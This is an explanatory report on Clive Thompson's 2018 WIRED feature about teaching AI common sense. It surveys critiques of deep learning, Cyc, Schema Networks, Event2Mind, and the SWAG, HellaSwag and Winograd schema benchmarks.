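# Clive Thompson's WIRED feature on teaching artificial intelligence common sense

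## The 2018 feature and the question it asked

WIRED published Clive Thompson's feature "How to Teach Artificial Intelligence Some Common Sense" in late 2018. It covers deep learning, the technique behind most AI products at the time, and the suspicion among some researchers that deep learning alone would never give machines the everyday knowledge that people take for granted. Thompson is a science and technology journalist who, according to his *About me* page, writes a monthly column for WIRED and contributes to the New York Times Magazine. His books include *Coders*, on how programmers think, and *Smarter Than You Think*, on how technology has helped human cognition.

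WIRED ran the feature in its issue on artificial intelligence, with a different title on the cover, "The Miseducation of Artificial Intelligence". Thompson discussed it in December 2018 on Cool Science Radio, a programme on the Utah station KPCW, which posted the recording as *How to Teach Artificial Intelligence Common Sense*. This report describes the feature's argument from published summaries and commentary, not from the magazine's text.

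The fullest of these is getAbstract's *How to Teach Artificial Intelligence Some Common Sense*, from a company that condenses books and articles. According to its summary, deep learning lets machines find patterns in vast amounts of data without human guidance, and speech recognition and driving software depend on it. Some scientists doubt that it can advance AI much further by itself. They argue that machines that teach themselves this way cannot reason or draw logical inferences, and lack the common sense that lets people use past experience to cope with something new. The engineering problem is tied to an old question about whether human minds start as blank slates or with some knowledge already in place. getAbstract's reviewer thinks scientists must settle that question before AI can match human intelligence. That seems too strong, since engineers can build both kinds of system and see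 which works better, but it shows how much the feature depended on a dispute in psychology.

### Learning from examples

An artificial neural network is a large mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. In a network that tells cats from dogs, a photograph goes in as a grid of numbers for the brightness and colour of each point. A layer of simple units multiplies those numbers by weights, adds up the results and passes them to the next layer, and the last layer produces a score for "cat" and a score for "dog". At the start the weights are random, so the scores are useless. A training program compares each score with the correct label, calculates whether slightly raising or lowering each weight would have reduced the error, and adjusts the weights accordingly. After many corrections, the network can sort photographs that were not in the training set, without anyone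 having written rules for telling the animals apart.

Deep learning means training many-layered networks like this on large amounts of data. The idea is decades old, but Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, dates its rise to about 2010, when huge datasets from the web, fast parallel chips and better training methods let researchers scale it up.

A language model applies the same procedure to text. It takes some words and predicts which are most likely to come next, as Mahowald defines it for lay readers in *GPT and Technofetishistic Egotism*. Nobody has to label the text, because the actual next word is always there to check the prediction against. Developers first pretrain the model on a large, general body of text. They can then fine-tune it, which means training it further on examples of a particular task. This two-stage method was only just coming into wide use when Thompson's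 feature appeared.

Systems that learn from examples can be brittle, meaning that they fail, often unpredictably, when a situation differs from those in their training data. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist, and Gary Marcus, a psychologist, both at New York University, gave an example in *Commonsense Reasoning and Commonsense Knowledge in Artificial Intelligence* (2015). Google Translate correctly translated "The electrician is working" and "The telephone is working" into German, using a verb that means "labours" for the first and one that means "functions" for the second. When Davis and Marcus put a few words between the subject and the verb, it got both wrong, using "functions" for the electrician who had come to fix the telephone and "labours" for the telephone on the desk. The program had relied on which words tend to occur near each other, so it failed when the subject and verb were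 further apart. Google Translate did not yet run on neural networks in 2015, so the example counts against statistical learning in general more than against deep learning.

### What people leave unsaid

AI researchers use "common sense" to mean the everyday knowledge of objects, people and events that is rarely stated, and the ability to reason with it. *Machine Common Sense Concept Paper* (Gunning, 2018), written for the US military's research agency DARPA in the same autumn as the feature, divides this knowledge into a rough grasp of physics, a rough grasp of other people's motives, and the facts an average adult knows. Common sense lets anyone judge whether an elephant will fit through a doorway, or understand that in "I saw the Grand Canyon flying to New York" it was the speaker who was flying.

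Davis and Marcus give more everyday examples. If you stick a pin into a carrot and pull it out, the hole is in the carrot. A robot waiter should not pour wine into a glass with a dead cockroach in it. Such knowledge is hard to collect because it is so obvious that books and websites rarely state it explicitly.

### Blank slates and head starts

In a January paper, *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, Marcus (2018) applied the old question about innateness to machines, asking whether AI systems need significant built-in machinery or whether powerful learning methods can start from nearly nothing. Hardly anyone holds either extreme position, since even a blank slate needs some way of learning, and believers in innate knowledge accept that experience matters. The disagreement is over how much machinery to build in and what kind.

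The case for a head start draws on research on infants. In *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016), Brenden Lake and colleagues call children's early understanding of number, space, physical objects and other minds "start-up software". Gunning writes that babies expect an object to hold together, to travel along a continuous path, and to move only when something touches it. Psychologists test for these expectations by staging events that break one of them and measuring the babies' surprise. They agree that such abilities emerge early and support later learning, but disagree on whether each belongs to a separate mental system.

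Marcus also made an argument from efficiency in *The Next Decade in AI* (2020), writing that the more a learner knows at the outset, the fewer possibilities it has to search through to learn the rest. His example is convolution, a design used in many image-recognition networks. It applies the same small set of weights to every part of a picture, so the network need not learn separately what a cat looks like in each corner. Engineers built that assumption in by hand and it proved enormously useful, so deep learning's own great success did not start from an entirely blank slate.

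However, early knowledge need not be innate. *The Philosophical Foundations of Growing AI Like A Child* (2025) points out that a general learning mechanism might organise itself very quickly in the first months of life. Even if human babies are born with such knowledge, another kind of learner might manage without it. Yann LeCun, then at Facebook, wanted to extend deep learning to common sense by "replacing symbols with vectors and replacing reasoning with algebra", as quoted by Gunning. In practice, that meant networks that predict what happens next in a video. Facebook researchers had already trained one to predict whether a small tower of blocks would fall. *Toward a New Science of Common Sense* (2021) reports general agreement that people learn most of their common sense from experience, but leaves open which parts of a machine's design must be in place before it starts learning.

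The infant studies are good evidence that human common sense starts before language and schooling. They are much weaker evidence about what a machine needs, since a machine can train on far more data than any baby encounters.

### An old problem by 2018

John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, speculated in the 1950s that formal logic could give programs common sense. By his test, which *Episodic Reasoning for Vision-Based Human Action Recognition* quotes, a program has common sense if it can deduce for itself a wide enough range of immediate consequences from what it is told and what it already knows. In 1960 Yehoshua Bar-Hillel pointed out that machine translation would need knowledge of the world to settle ambiguities. In a later example from Terry Winograd, the city council refused the demonstrators a permit because "they" feared violence. Here "they" means the council, but replacing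 "feared" with "advocated" makes it mean the demonstrators. Readers can't tell which group is meant from the grammar. Davis and Marcus note that researchers now call such pairs Winograd schemas.

In the 1980s, companies invested in expert systems, programs that apply rules written by human specialists for one field. Mitchell explains that these too turned out brittle, because the specialists relied on background knowledge they never thought to write down. One such program diagnosed a Chevrolet with measles. The car belonged to the computer scientist Doug Lenat, who loved telling the story, according to Stanford Magazine's *He Taught AI the Facts of Life* (2023).

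Davis and Marcus counted four parts of the problem that researchers understood well by 2015: sorting things into categories, reasoning about time, reasoning about simple actions, and working out whether one quantity rises or falls when another changes. For example, a program given the facts that Lassie is a dog, dogs are mammals and mammals are furry can conclude that Lassie is furry. They found progress in other areas very slow and gave several reasons.

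Researchers had barely studied many of the relevant subjects, such as what ordinary people know about living things or social institutions. Scenes that look simple also have an intricate logic. In *The Godfather*, a film producer named Woltz wakes to find a horse's severed head in his bed. Viewers understand at once that Hagen, the Mafia lawyer, arranged this to make Woltz realise that Hagen could have him killed, and that Hagen foresaw Woltz would work this out. Nobody knew how to put all of that into a form a computer could use. Most everyday conclusions are also only plausible. People jump to them from typical cases, similar cases or missing information, and no single theory covered all these ways of reasoning.

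Common-sense reasoning is also hard because a few situations come up constantly and a vast number, the long tail, come up almost never. Davis and Marcus searched Google for the phrase "moldy blueberry soda", which anyone can understand, and found no instance of it. Research on such problems tends to progress quickly to mediocre results and then very slowly, because nearly all the remaining errors are rare cases. It is also hard to choose how general a piece of knowledge should be. A rule about pins and carrots is too narrow, but a broader rule about sharp things making holes has to account for a spade in the ground, a finger through a knitted mitten, and a pin in water, where the hole closes at once.

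Their last reason is that a machine with a little common sense is not worth much. The large reward comes only when most of the work is done, which makes it awkward to ask anyone to fund that work.

Some of these difficulties mainly affect people who try to write knowledge down. One is deciding how general to make a rule, although Davis and Marcus add that a system that compares new cases with old ones still needs the right features to compare. Deep learning depends on a network being able to find those features itself. The long tail of rare cases is a problem for both approaches. A network that learns from text will find few warnings about cockroaches in wine glasses, so it must infer what to do from something else.

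### Cyc

Lenat chose to write the knowledge down anyway. The Cyc project, which began in 1984 and took its name from "encyclopedia", set out to encode the common sense that people already have when they read an encyclopedia. Lenat (1995) gives examples in *CYC*: nobody eats while asleep, you can usually see other people's noses but not their hearts, and cutting a lump of peanut butter in half makes two lumps of peanut butter, but cutting a table in half doesn't make two tables.

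Lenat chose this route because the alternatives looked circular. A program can't pick up common sense from reading unless it understands the text, which already requires common sense. He planned to "prime the pump" with about a million hand-written statements, after which the system would know enough to start learning the rest by reading in the mid-1990s.

Cyc's staff write each statement in a formal logic, and a program they call an inference engine combines statements to derive new ones. One statement is that any two professions are likely to be independent unless one is a specialised form of the other. From that and about a thousand entries such as "Surgeons are doctors", the engine can derive statements like "Surgeons are rarely masons", so the staff don't have to enter a million of them by hand.

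Each statement is true only by default and belongs to one or more contexts with their own assumptions. The rule about seeing noses can therefore coexist with a rule that you see nothing in total darkness. When rules conflict, the engine compares the arguments for and against. Lenat's team wanted a logic that could express beliefs about other people's wishes, so it gave up any guarantee that the engine would find every conclusion that follows.

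By 1995 the project had taken a person-century of work and had its million statements, but the self-sustaining growth did not follow. Yuxi Liu, in the essay *Cyc*, puts the eventual total at 30 million rules, $200 million and 2,000 person-years, and finds no evidence of general intelligence in the result. Gunning mainly blames the brittleness of symbolic logic. Cyc's concepts are sharply defined, unlike human ones, so a question in ordinary English never quite matches the symbols, and every new application needs its own tailoring.

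Outsiders had trouble judging Cyc. Davis and Marcus found no systematic public evaluation of it and few published examples of its common-sense reasoning. The free version of 2012 held about two million facts, mostly about which things belong to which categories. Scientists who tried the larger research version reported more than 20,000 contexts, some almost empty, in a hierarchy up to 50 levels deep. Chaudhri, Baru and colleagues (2025) judged in *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI* that restricted access also kept an open community from forming around the system.

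Cyc did have a strength, since its engine can show every step of an argument and where each fact came from. In *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, Lenat and Marcus (2023) proposed combining this ability with the fluency of language models. Cyc was also a closed system that outsiders could not test properly, which makes it a poor experiment on whether hand-written knowledge can work at all. But Lenat predicted specifically that a machine with enough rules would start learning for itself, and decades of work give little reason to believe it.

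Other groups tried to gather the knowledge with less labor. NELL, a program that had been extracting facts from the web since 2010, had rated about two million of them as high-confidence by January 2015, but Davis and Marcus found that it listed 9,047 amphibians and no poems. Crowdsourcing, in which many people online each write or label small pieces of data, gave more sensible answers, but its categories were muddled. ConceptNet, a network of everyday facts that came partly from volunteers, listed "cook" as both a person and an activity, and both cooks and cakes as useful for satisfying hunger. Davis and Marcus imagined a well-meaning robot fricasseeing the cook as a result. They also complained that the field had essentially no benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions for comparing systems), so nobody could say precisely how far a machine was from common sense.

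## Why critics thought deep learning would stall

Marcus (2018) had already argued against relying on deep learning alone when the feature appeared. In *Deep Learning*, published that January, he listed ten weaknesses of the technique and warned that it might be "approaching a wall".

In 2012 a neural network achieved record results on ImageNet, a contest in recognising objects in photographs, and companies had since spent billions of dollars competing for specialists. Andrew Ng, a prominent advocate, had suggested that AI could probably automate any mental task that takes a typical person less than a second, either now or soon. Marcus thought this far too optimistic. Researchers had 3D-printed a turtle that a neural network classified as a rifle, a mistake no person would make.

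Some insiders also had doubts about deep learning. François Chollet of Google, who wrote a popular software library for neural networks, said in December 2017 that vision and speech had reached diminishing returns. MIT Technology Review (2017) had pointed out that almost every recent advance depended on a breakthrough 1980s method for training many-layered networks. Geoffrey Hinton, who helped pioneer that method, told the news site Axios he was "deeply suspicious" of it because it relied on labelled data.

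Marcus conceded that with unlimited data and computing power, there might be little need for anything but deep learning. But real data are limited, so a system has to handle cases that were not in its training data. Marcus distinguished interpolation, which fills the gaps between known examples, from extrapolation, which goes beyond the region they cover. Deep learning interpolates well if it has plenty of examples, a limited set of possible answers, and new cases that resemble the old ones, but everyday life seldom meets those conditions.

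### Marcus's objections

Five of the ten weaknesses bear directly on common sense. One is that deep learning needs a lot of data. Marcus invented the word "schmister" for a sister aged between 10 and 21. Anyone who hears that definition can say at once whether they have a schmister, but a neural network of the time had no way to learn a concept from a definition. The 2012 ImageNet network had needed about a million labelled pictures to learn roughly a thousand categories. In experiments by Marcus and colleagues, seven-month-old babies picked up abstract patterns from two minutes of made-up speech. LeCun did not dispute the gap, and told Fortune (2019) that a computer would need thousands of pictures of elephants to recognise one, while children learn much faster.

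Marcus also thought deep learning was poor at transfer, which means applying what a system learned in one situation to a different one. In a popular reading test, programs had to find the answer to a question in a short passage. One program correctly named John Elway as a winning Super Bowl quarterback. Robin Jia and Percy Liang then added an irrelevant sentence about a made-up player in a made-up game. Across sixteen programs, such additions cut average accuracy from 75% to 36%.

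Even the unaltered test was fairly easy, because the passage always contained the answer. Programs did much worse at open-ended inference, where they had to combine several sentences or use background knowledge. Readers of fiction make such inferences constantly, as when they work out what a character wants from a few lines of indirect dialogue.

Deep learning networks also lacked prior knowledge. The Facebook network that predicted whether block towers would fall had no physics built in, so it approximated Newton's laws from pixels, although physicists have known those laws for centuries. Marcus partly blamed the culture of machine learning, in which researchers compete on datasets that contain everything a problem requires. No such dataset covers how to fix a bicycle with a rope caught in its spokes. Engineers also had no obvious place to put a statement such as "all men are mortal", because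 a network stores information as correlations spread over its weights.

Correlations also leave out what causes what. A network can easily learn that taller children know more words, but it has more trouble representing the reason, which is that children grow and learn words over the same years. The difference matters once a system has to choose an action, since making a child taller would not improve the child's vocabulary.

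### Why a network answered 14 when given 15

Marcus saw many of these weaknesses as forms of one problem, the failure to generalise beyond the training data. He had demonstrated it in 1997 with simple three-layer networks that had to copy a number. The networks handled numbers in binary, with one unit for each digit, so 12 was 1100. Marcus trained them on even numbers such as 2, 4, 8 and 12. They could then copy some even numbers they had not seen, such as 6 and 14, but they failed on every odd number, answering 14 when given 15, for example.

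In binary, 15 is 1111 and 14 is 1110, so the network got only the last digit wrong. The training numbers were all even, and even numbers end in 0, so the last input unit was always off during training. A unit that is off adds nothing to the sums in the next layer, so training did not adjust that unit's weights. The correct last digit of the output was also always 0, so the network learned to give 0 there regardless of the input. Adding units or layers made no difference.

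Marcus wrote in *The Next Decade in AI* that people see immediately that the last digit should work like the others. *Generalisation in Neural Networks Does not Require Feature Overlap* (2021) reports that people in his original study copied the odd numbers without trouble.

*Extrapolation in NLP* (Mitchell, Minervini and colleagues, 2018) reports that many readers ridiculed the task. Those readers had a point, because "copy the number" and "round down to an even number" fit the training data equally well. Mitchell and colleagues also found the task surprisingly easy to solve. Their plain network failed on the odd numbers, but four variants got them almost perfectly right. One swapped the roles of 0 and 1, which they called "at best a cheap hack". Another avoided the difficulty by first converting the digits into a single quantity. A third forced everything in the input to reappear in the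 output. The most instructive variant used convolution, which made the last digit share its weights with the others, so whatever the network learned about them also applied to it.

Marcus had already granted that convolution solves problems of this type, but he did not consider it a general solution. The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich objected that no method really extrapolates. He argued that apparent extrapolation is interpolation in a representation that makes the old and new cases look alike. Dietterich thereby conceded a good deal to Marcus, because a system still has to get that representation somehow. *Generalizing Outside the Training Set* (2020) supports the point with a related task, recognising whether two symbols are identical. Networks could not extend the rule to new symbols when each symbol had its own unit, but they partly could when symbols were patterns across shared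 units.

Mitchell and colleagues found the same problem in language. If one sentence contradicts another, the second also contradicts the first. A standard network recognised 86% of the contradictions in a test set, but only 78% when the researchers reversed the order of the sentences. A version with the symmetry built in scored about 85% in either order. Together, these results suggest that networks need suitable built-in assumptions to generalise as people do, but they don't show that those assumptions must be logical rules.

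### The Breakout experiment

In the Atari game Breakout, the player slides a paddle along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball into rows of bricks, which break and score points. The AI company DeepMind had built programs, called agents, that learned such games by reinforcement learning. An agent tries moves, and training adjusts its network to favour the ones that bring more reward. Commentary on a popular video claimed that after 240 minutes one agent had realised it should dig a tunnel through the bricks. Marcus doubted that the agent had any concept of a tunnel or a wall. His main evidence came from Vicarious, an AI company in California.

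In *Schema Networks*, Kansky, Silver and colleagues (2017) tested A3C, one of DeepMind's more efficient later agents, against their own program. A3C learns which moves lead to rewards, while Schema Networks learn how the game works and then plan their moves.

A schema is a cause-and-effect rule about objects. One for Breakout might state that if the ball is moving down and the paddle is directly beneath it, the ball will bounce up. All the preconditions have to hold, so AND joins them. The ball might also bounce up off something else, so OR joins the alternative causes of one event. With probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, the two operations are:

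- AND = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ
- OR = 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*ₙ)

If an event has two possible causes, each with a probability of 0.5, the event has a probability of 0.75. If no schema predicts a change in an object's position, the object stays where it is.

The program learns schemas by comparing each frame of the game with the next. It looks for simple rules that make no false predictions on the data, and keeps adding rules to cover events that the existing ones miss. Each rule applies to any objects in the right relation to one another, so the program can use what it learns from one brick on all the others.

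The program chooses its moves by planning backward from a goal. It first roughly estimates which rewards are within reach, picks the soonest, and searches for a chain of causes that leads back to the present. For example, a brick breaks if the ball hits it, the ball goes there if it leaves the paddle at a certain point, and the paddle reaches that point if it moves left now. If the search fails, the program tries another reward. It also looks for ways to avoid losing points. The program can plan this way because it keeps alternative causes separate, so it can pick one and bring it about.

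Kansky and colleagues then changed the game and let both programs play without further training. A3C had trained on 200,000 frames of standard Breakout, and Schema Networks on 100,000 frames of a smaller version. One version of A3C received the same information about objects as Schema Networks, and another received only the picture. The scores are averages per game.

| Version of Breakout | Schema Networks | A3C with object information | A3C with picture only |
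|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 36.33 | not given | not given |
| Paddle a few pixels higher | 41.42 | 11.10 | 0.60 |
| Wall in the middle of the screen | 35.22 | 8.00 | 9.55 |
| Target that reappears in random places | 21.38 | 6.88 | 6.83 |
| Three balls to juggle, no bricks | −0.11 | −17.52 | −39.35 |

A human player would barely notice that the paddle had moved up a few pixels. The averages even favour A3C, because they include only its best two training runs out of five but all five runs of Schema Networks. Kansky and colleagues also tried Progressive Networks, an extension of A3C designed for transfer. These needed substantial extra training to cope with the wall, while Schema Networks needed none.

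But the comparison omits A3C's score on the standard game, so readers can't tell how much of its deficit came from the changes and how much from weaker play in general. A separate test of whether the programs had learned what caused rewards was also less decisive. The programs lost points for hitting bricks of certain colours, and the researchers put all of those bricks on one side of the screen. Schema Networks averaged 5.77 and A3C with object information averaged 1.55, a difference smaller than the standard deviation of either program's scores.

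Schema Networks also learned in an easy setting. The researchers supplied the objects, down to a label for each pixel of the paddle, so the program didn't have to find them in an image. The game was deterministic: the same move in the same situation always had the same result. Kansky and colleagues demonstrated the method only on variants of Breakout, and Marcus noted that it apparently lacked the range of DeepMind's system, which could learn many games. *Delta Schema Network in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes a successor, again tested on Breakout. The results are therefore much better evidence that A3C is brittle than that Schema Networks are a practical alternative.

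Later work has confirmed the brittleness. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) coloured Breakout's paddle and ball red. One agent's score fell from 391 to 4, and the score of another with a more complex network fell from 303 to 76. Human players in the study improved on most of the simplified games they tried. Agents given a list of objects instead of pixels coped with new colours, but many still failed when the gameplay changed. Explicit rules have since returned, this time written by a language model. In *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning When We Can Read the World*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) had a model write them from a game's source code, and the results matched or beat reinforcement learning.

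### Claims that others could check

Marcus's boldest claim was that common-sense problems lay essentially outside the scope of deep learning, which had "little to offer" them. As far as he knew, nobody had even tried to solve them that way. He illustrated this with three questions from his earlier article with Davis: whether Prince William was taller than his baby son George, whether you could make a salad out of a polyester shirt, and whether sticking a pin into a carrot makes a hole in the carrot or the pin.

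The questions Davis and Marcus had chosen sound silly because people rely on the answers without noticing. Someone who sees a six-foot person holding a two-foot person, and hears that they are father and son, knows at once which is the father. A cook who runs out of lettuce doesn't consider using clothes in the salad instead.

Marcus worded most of his ten objections cautiously, as limits of deep learning "thus far", so later progress could not refute them. He made a stronger claim about common sense. He took the three questions as a sign that AI would need entirely different tools alongside deep learning, so a neural network that answered such questions reliably without those tools would be evidence against him. He also proposed harder tests, such as watching any video and explaining what the main character wants, passing the Allen Institute's eighth-grade science challenge, getting better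 at one shooting game by playing another, or, for a robot, assembling IKEA shelves from the instructions.

He wanted to keep deep learning, which he compared to a power screwdriver, useful but no substitute for a hammer or a wrench. He preferred a hybrid in which neural networks handle perception and symbolic programs handle reasoning. An equation such as *f* = *ma* works for any mass and acceleration, including values nobody has tried, and he found that neural networks lacked this kind of generalisation. He admitted that symbolic systems had often proved brittle by themselves, as Cyc had, but pointed out that most were built with far less data and computing power.

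### Learning without labels

Marcus reported that Hinton and LeCun had a different remedy, unsupervised learning, which needs no human labels. Some unsupervised systems group similar inputs. LeCun favoured training systems to predict the next frame of a video. Like predicting the next word of a text, this offers an almost unlimited supply of training examples.

LeCun connected this to common sense. In the abstract of a lecture, *Deep Unsupervised Learning*, he argued that machines would have to train on unannotated natural data. He developed the idea in a June 2018 talk, *The Power and Limits Of Deep Learning*, saying that people and animals learn most of what they know about the world by watching it, and that what we call common sense may be the ability to fill in missing information. Someone with a good predictive model can work out what will happen next, what must have happened before,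 or what is hidden from view.

Marcus considered such methods useful but did not think they would fix the weaknesses he had listed. The systems would still need huge amounts of data and still lack explicit variables, the placeholders that let a rule apply to anything. He saw no progress towards open-ended inference either. He was more interested in how children set themselves problems, as when his daughter worked out how to climb through the gap between the seat and the back of a chair.

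His objection about data was weaker than it looked, since unlabelled data are so plentiful that a system that learns inefficiently might still get enough. His doubt about inference was harder to answer in advance, because nobody knew what a network would have to learn to predict well.

Text turned out to be easier to predict than video. In 2020, LeCun noted in *Learning From Observation* that networks trained to fill in missing words already had the best results on all the major language benchmarks. Such a network can give "cat" and "dog" each a probability instead of choosing one as the missing word. Researchers had no equally good way to represent all the frames that might come next in a video.

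## How the Allen Institute tried to build common sense, and what overtook it

In February 2018, a month after Marcus published his ten objections, the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence (2018) announced that Paul Allen, the co-founder of Microsoft, would give it $125 million over three years. Allen had founded the institute, a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, four years earlier. The money was for its existing work and for Project Alexandria, a new effort on common sense. GeekWire, citing the New York Times, reported that this would double the institute's budget. Marcus welcomed the project and said that the only serious large-scale attempt before it, evidently Cyc, had come more than three decades earlier.

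Oren Etzioni, the institute's chief executive, said that no AI system in use could reliably tell you whether the socks you put in a drawer would still be there tomorrow. Schaffhauser (2018) reports in *Microsoft Co-Founder Invests in Pursuit for AI Common Sense* that the team planned to extract common-sense knowledge from text, images and video, get more from crowdworkers, and put it all in one repository that any researcher could use.

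That sounds a lot like Cyc, but Etzioni explained the difference in an interview with Ford (2019), in *The AI Paradox*. Cyc's staff had no good way to measure their progress, so Etzioni wanted to start with a benchmark for common sense, then build systems and test them against it. The institute already worked this way on school exams, where its programs got "something like a D" on a full test. They could represent photosynthesis easily enough, but they struggled when asked what happens to a plant in a dark room if you move it nearer the window, because they had to work out that it would get more light.

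Ford also asked whether common sense might emerge from deep learning with enough data. Etzioni replied that he had seen no data to support this, and would be very excited if any appeared.

### Would common sense make AI safer?

Boyle's *Will common-sense AI keep us safer?* summarises another of Etzioni's arguments for the project, that common sense would make AI safer for people. This is plausible for accidents like the one Davis and Marcus imagined, in which a robot cooks a human chef without meaning harm. Nobody can list everything a robot must not do, so it helps if the robot can work most of it out for itself.

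The argument is weaker for a system that understands people well but pursues a harmful goal, or works for someone who does. Common sense might even make such a system more effective. Etzioni told Ford that many worries about AI are about autonomy, or how much a system does without a person's approval. A computer virus has little intelligence but a lot of autonomy. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo plays brilliantly but doesn't start another game until somebody presses a button. Etzioni thought society could choose how much autonomy to allow, and that choice is separate from how much common sense a machine has.

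### Event2Mind

GeekWire reported that the institute chose Yejin Choi, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, to lead Alexandria. She studied how machines could handle meanings that a text implies but doesn't state. She told Axios, in *Yejin Choi*, that nobody teaches children that elephants are bigger than butterflies, yet anyone can say which is bigger. She thought ordinary writing contained indirect evidence of such facts. For example, people write about entering and leaving their houses, which implies that a house is bigger than a person. This partly answered Davis and Marcus's complaint that books and websites leave out the obvious.

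*Event2Mind* (Rashkin, Sap and colleagues, 2018), which Choi co-wrote, addressed the part of common sense that concerns why people do things and how they and others feel afterwards. For example, if someone drinks coffee in the morning, they probably want to stay awake and will probably feel alert.

The researchers first collected short descriptions of events from stories, blogs, a large Google collection of phrases, and Wiktionary's idioms. They replaced people with variables, as in "PersonX starts to yell at PersonY", and left a blank where the details varied too much to matter. This gave them 24,716 events.

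They then showed each event to three crowdworkers. The workers said whether PersonX had caused the event on purpose, and if so, gave up to three reasons in their own words. They also described how PersonX and anyone else would feel afterwards. For the yelling, they suggested that PersonX wanted to express anger or get PersonY's full attention, and that PersonY might feel shocked or humiliated.

To check how far the workers agreed, the researchers used Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce. If *p*ₒ is the observed rate of agreement and *p*ₑ is the rate expected by chance, then:

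κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Event2Mind's average was 0.45. If two workers would agree half the time by chance, for instance, a kappa of 0.45 means they agreed 72.5% of the time. The average covers only the multiple-choice questions, such as whether there was any intention, and not the descriptions workers wrote.

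Agreement of 0.45 would be poor if each question had one right answer. Rashkin and colleagues argued that these questions often have several, since a person who has just taken a test may feel relieved, stressed or both. They therefore trained a network to produce a range of likely answers.

The network turns each word of an event into a list of numbers and compresses these into a single list for the whole phrase. Three more networks use that list to predict PersonX's intention, PersonX's reaction and other people's reactions. In the design that worked better for intentions, these three networks produce each answer one word at a time. The researchers trained all the parts together on 80% of the events and kept 10% for the final test.

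The researchers measured recall at ten, which is how often a crowdworker's answer appeared among the network's ten most likely answers. The networks that wrote word by word scored 40% to 43% on intentions and 38% to 40% on PersonX's feelings. They scored much higher on other people's feelings, at 66% or 67%, mainly because most events involve nobody else, so "none" was usually correct.

Recall at ten is lenient because it allows ten guesses, but it can count a sensible answer as a miss if no worker gave it. The researchers therefore also asked people to pick out the generated answers that made sense. Event2Mind showed that a network could make reasonable guesses about events it had never seen, which a table of stored facts could not do. But it only covered short phrases about stereotypical behaviour, and people had to spend thousands of hours writing down obvious inferences to produce its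 training data.

### SWAG and BERT

Choi had told Axios that her first goal was a benchmark. She and her colleagues published one in August 2018. Zellers, Bisk and colleagues (2018), in *SWAG*, took 113,000 questions from the captions of consecutive moments in videos. Each question gives the start of a scene and four possible continuations. A woman on stage takes a seat at the piano, for example, and the program must choose what she does next:

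- sits on a bench as her sister plays with the doll
- smiles with someone as the music plays
- is in the crowd, watching the dancers
- nervously sets her fingers on the keys

People chose the right ending 88% of the time. The best programs scored below 60%, where guessing would give 25%.

The wrong answers were the difficult part to write. When people make up wrong answers for a test, they leave traces of style, such as a favourite word or a typical length, and a network can learn to spot these without understanding the question. SWAG's designers tried to prevent this with a procedure they called adversarial filtering:

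1. A language model writes 1,023 possible endings for each scene. Most are on topic but make little physical sense.
2. The researchers give each scene a small selection of these as wrong answers, then randomly divide the scenes into two groups.
3. They train a set of simple programs on the first group to tell real endings from generated ones by style alone.
4. They run those programs on the second group. Where a wrong ending is easy to spot, they replace it with one that looks more like the real thing.
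5. They divide the scenes again and repeat the process until the programs do little better than chance.
6. Crowdworkers check the results and reject endings that are gibberish or as good as the real one.

This seemed thorough, but BERT, a language model from Google, soon scored over 86% on the benchmark, almost as high as people. BERT came out in late 2018, after SWAG and at about the same time as Thompson's feature. The New York Times ran the headline "finally, a machine that can finish your sentence." BERT's developers had pretrained it on Wikipedia and books by having it predict missing words, a kind of training that LeCun later praised.

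SWAG's designers suspected that BERT had found another shortcut. In *HellaSwag*, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) fine-tuned and tested it on altered versions of the questions. BERT scored 86.7% on the normal version and still scored 74.8% when they removed the opening scene and left only the four endings. Choosing the right ending should require knowing the scene, so the endings themselves must have contained clues to the answer. Even with the scene removed and the words of each ending scrambled, BERT scored 60.4%, better than earlier programs had done on the complete questions.

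The weakness was in the filtering. An older language model had written the wrong endings, and the simple programs that checked them could not detect all the ways in which its style differed from a person's. BERT could detect the differences they missed, but it approached human scores only after training on more than 16,000 example questions, which suggests that it was learning the dataset's quirks from those examples.

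Zellers and colleagues then repeated the procedure with stronger tools. They used GPT, a newer language model from OpenAI, to write the endings and BERT to filter them, and they added longer passages from the how-to site WikiHow. On the resulting benchmark, HellaSwag, people scored 95.6% and BERT 47.3%. A BERT model fine-tuned on SWAG scored only 34.6% on HellaSwag, so it transferred little of what it had learned.

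The size of that gap partly reflects how the researchers selected the endings. They kept those that fooled BERT and threw out those that fooled people. On the video captions, people at first scored only 60%, and reached 94% after several rounds in which the team replaced endings that looked realistic. HellaSwag therefore doesn't measure how much common sense BERT lacked. The test without the opening scene is more convincing, since it shows directly that a program could do well on SWAG without doing the task. Zellers and colleagues concluded that benchmarks have to keep changing as models improve, and that a task is solved only when nobody can build a harder version that people still find easy.

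### The trophy and the suitcase

Winograd schemas, the pairs of sentences that differ in a word or two, went through a similar reversal. The computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed them as a test of understanding in a 2011 paper. His best-known example is "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large." Here "it" refers to the trophy, but if you change "large" to "small", "it" refers to the suitcase. To see why, you need to know that an object won't fit in a container if the object is too big or the container is too small.

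The pairs rule out many simple tricks. A program that always picks the nearest noun will get one sentence right and the other wrong, so it will average 50%, the same as guessing. Levesque also wanted to exclude pairs that a program could solve by knowing which words often occur together. For example, a sentence about a racecar overtaking a school bus because "it" was going so fast would be unsuitable, since "racecar" and "fast" tend to appear together.

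Good schemas are hard to write. Davis wrote most of the original collection, at about three an hour, and the standard version has only 273 sentences. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022), by Kocijan, Davis, Marcus and colleagues, describes how programs fared on the challenge. At the only contest, in 2016, the best of six programs scored 58% on a preliminary round of 60 pronoun problems. Most of the others relied on hand-coded knowledge that covered only the published examples, so they did no better than chance on new ones. In 2018, programs based on BERT still did no better on a related set of problems than they would have by always giving the most common answer.

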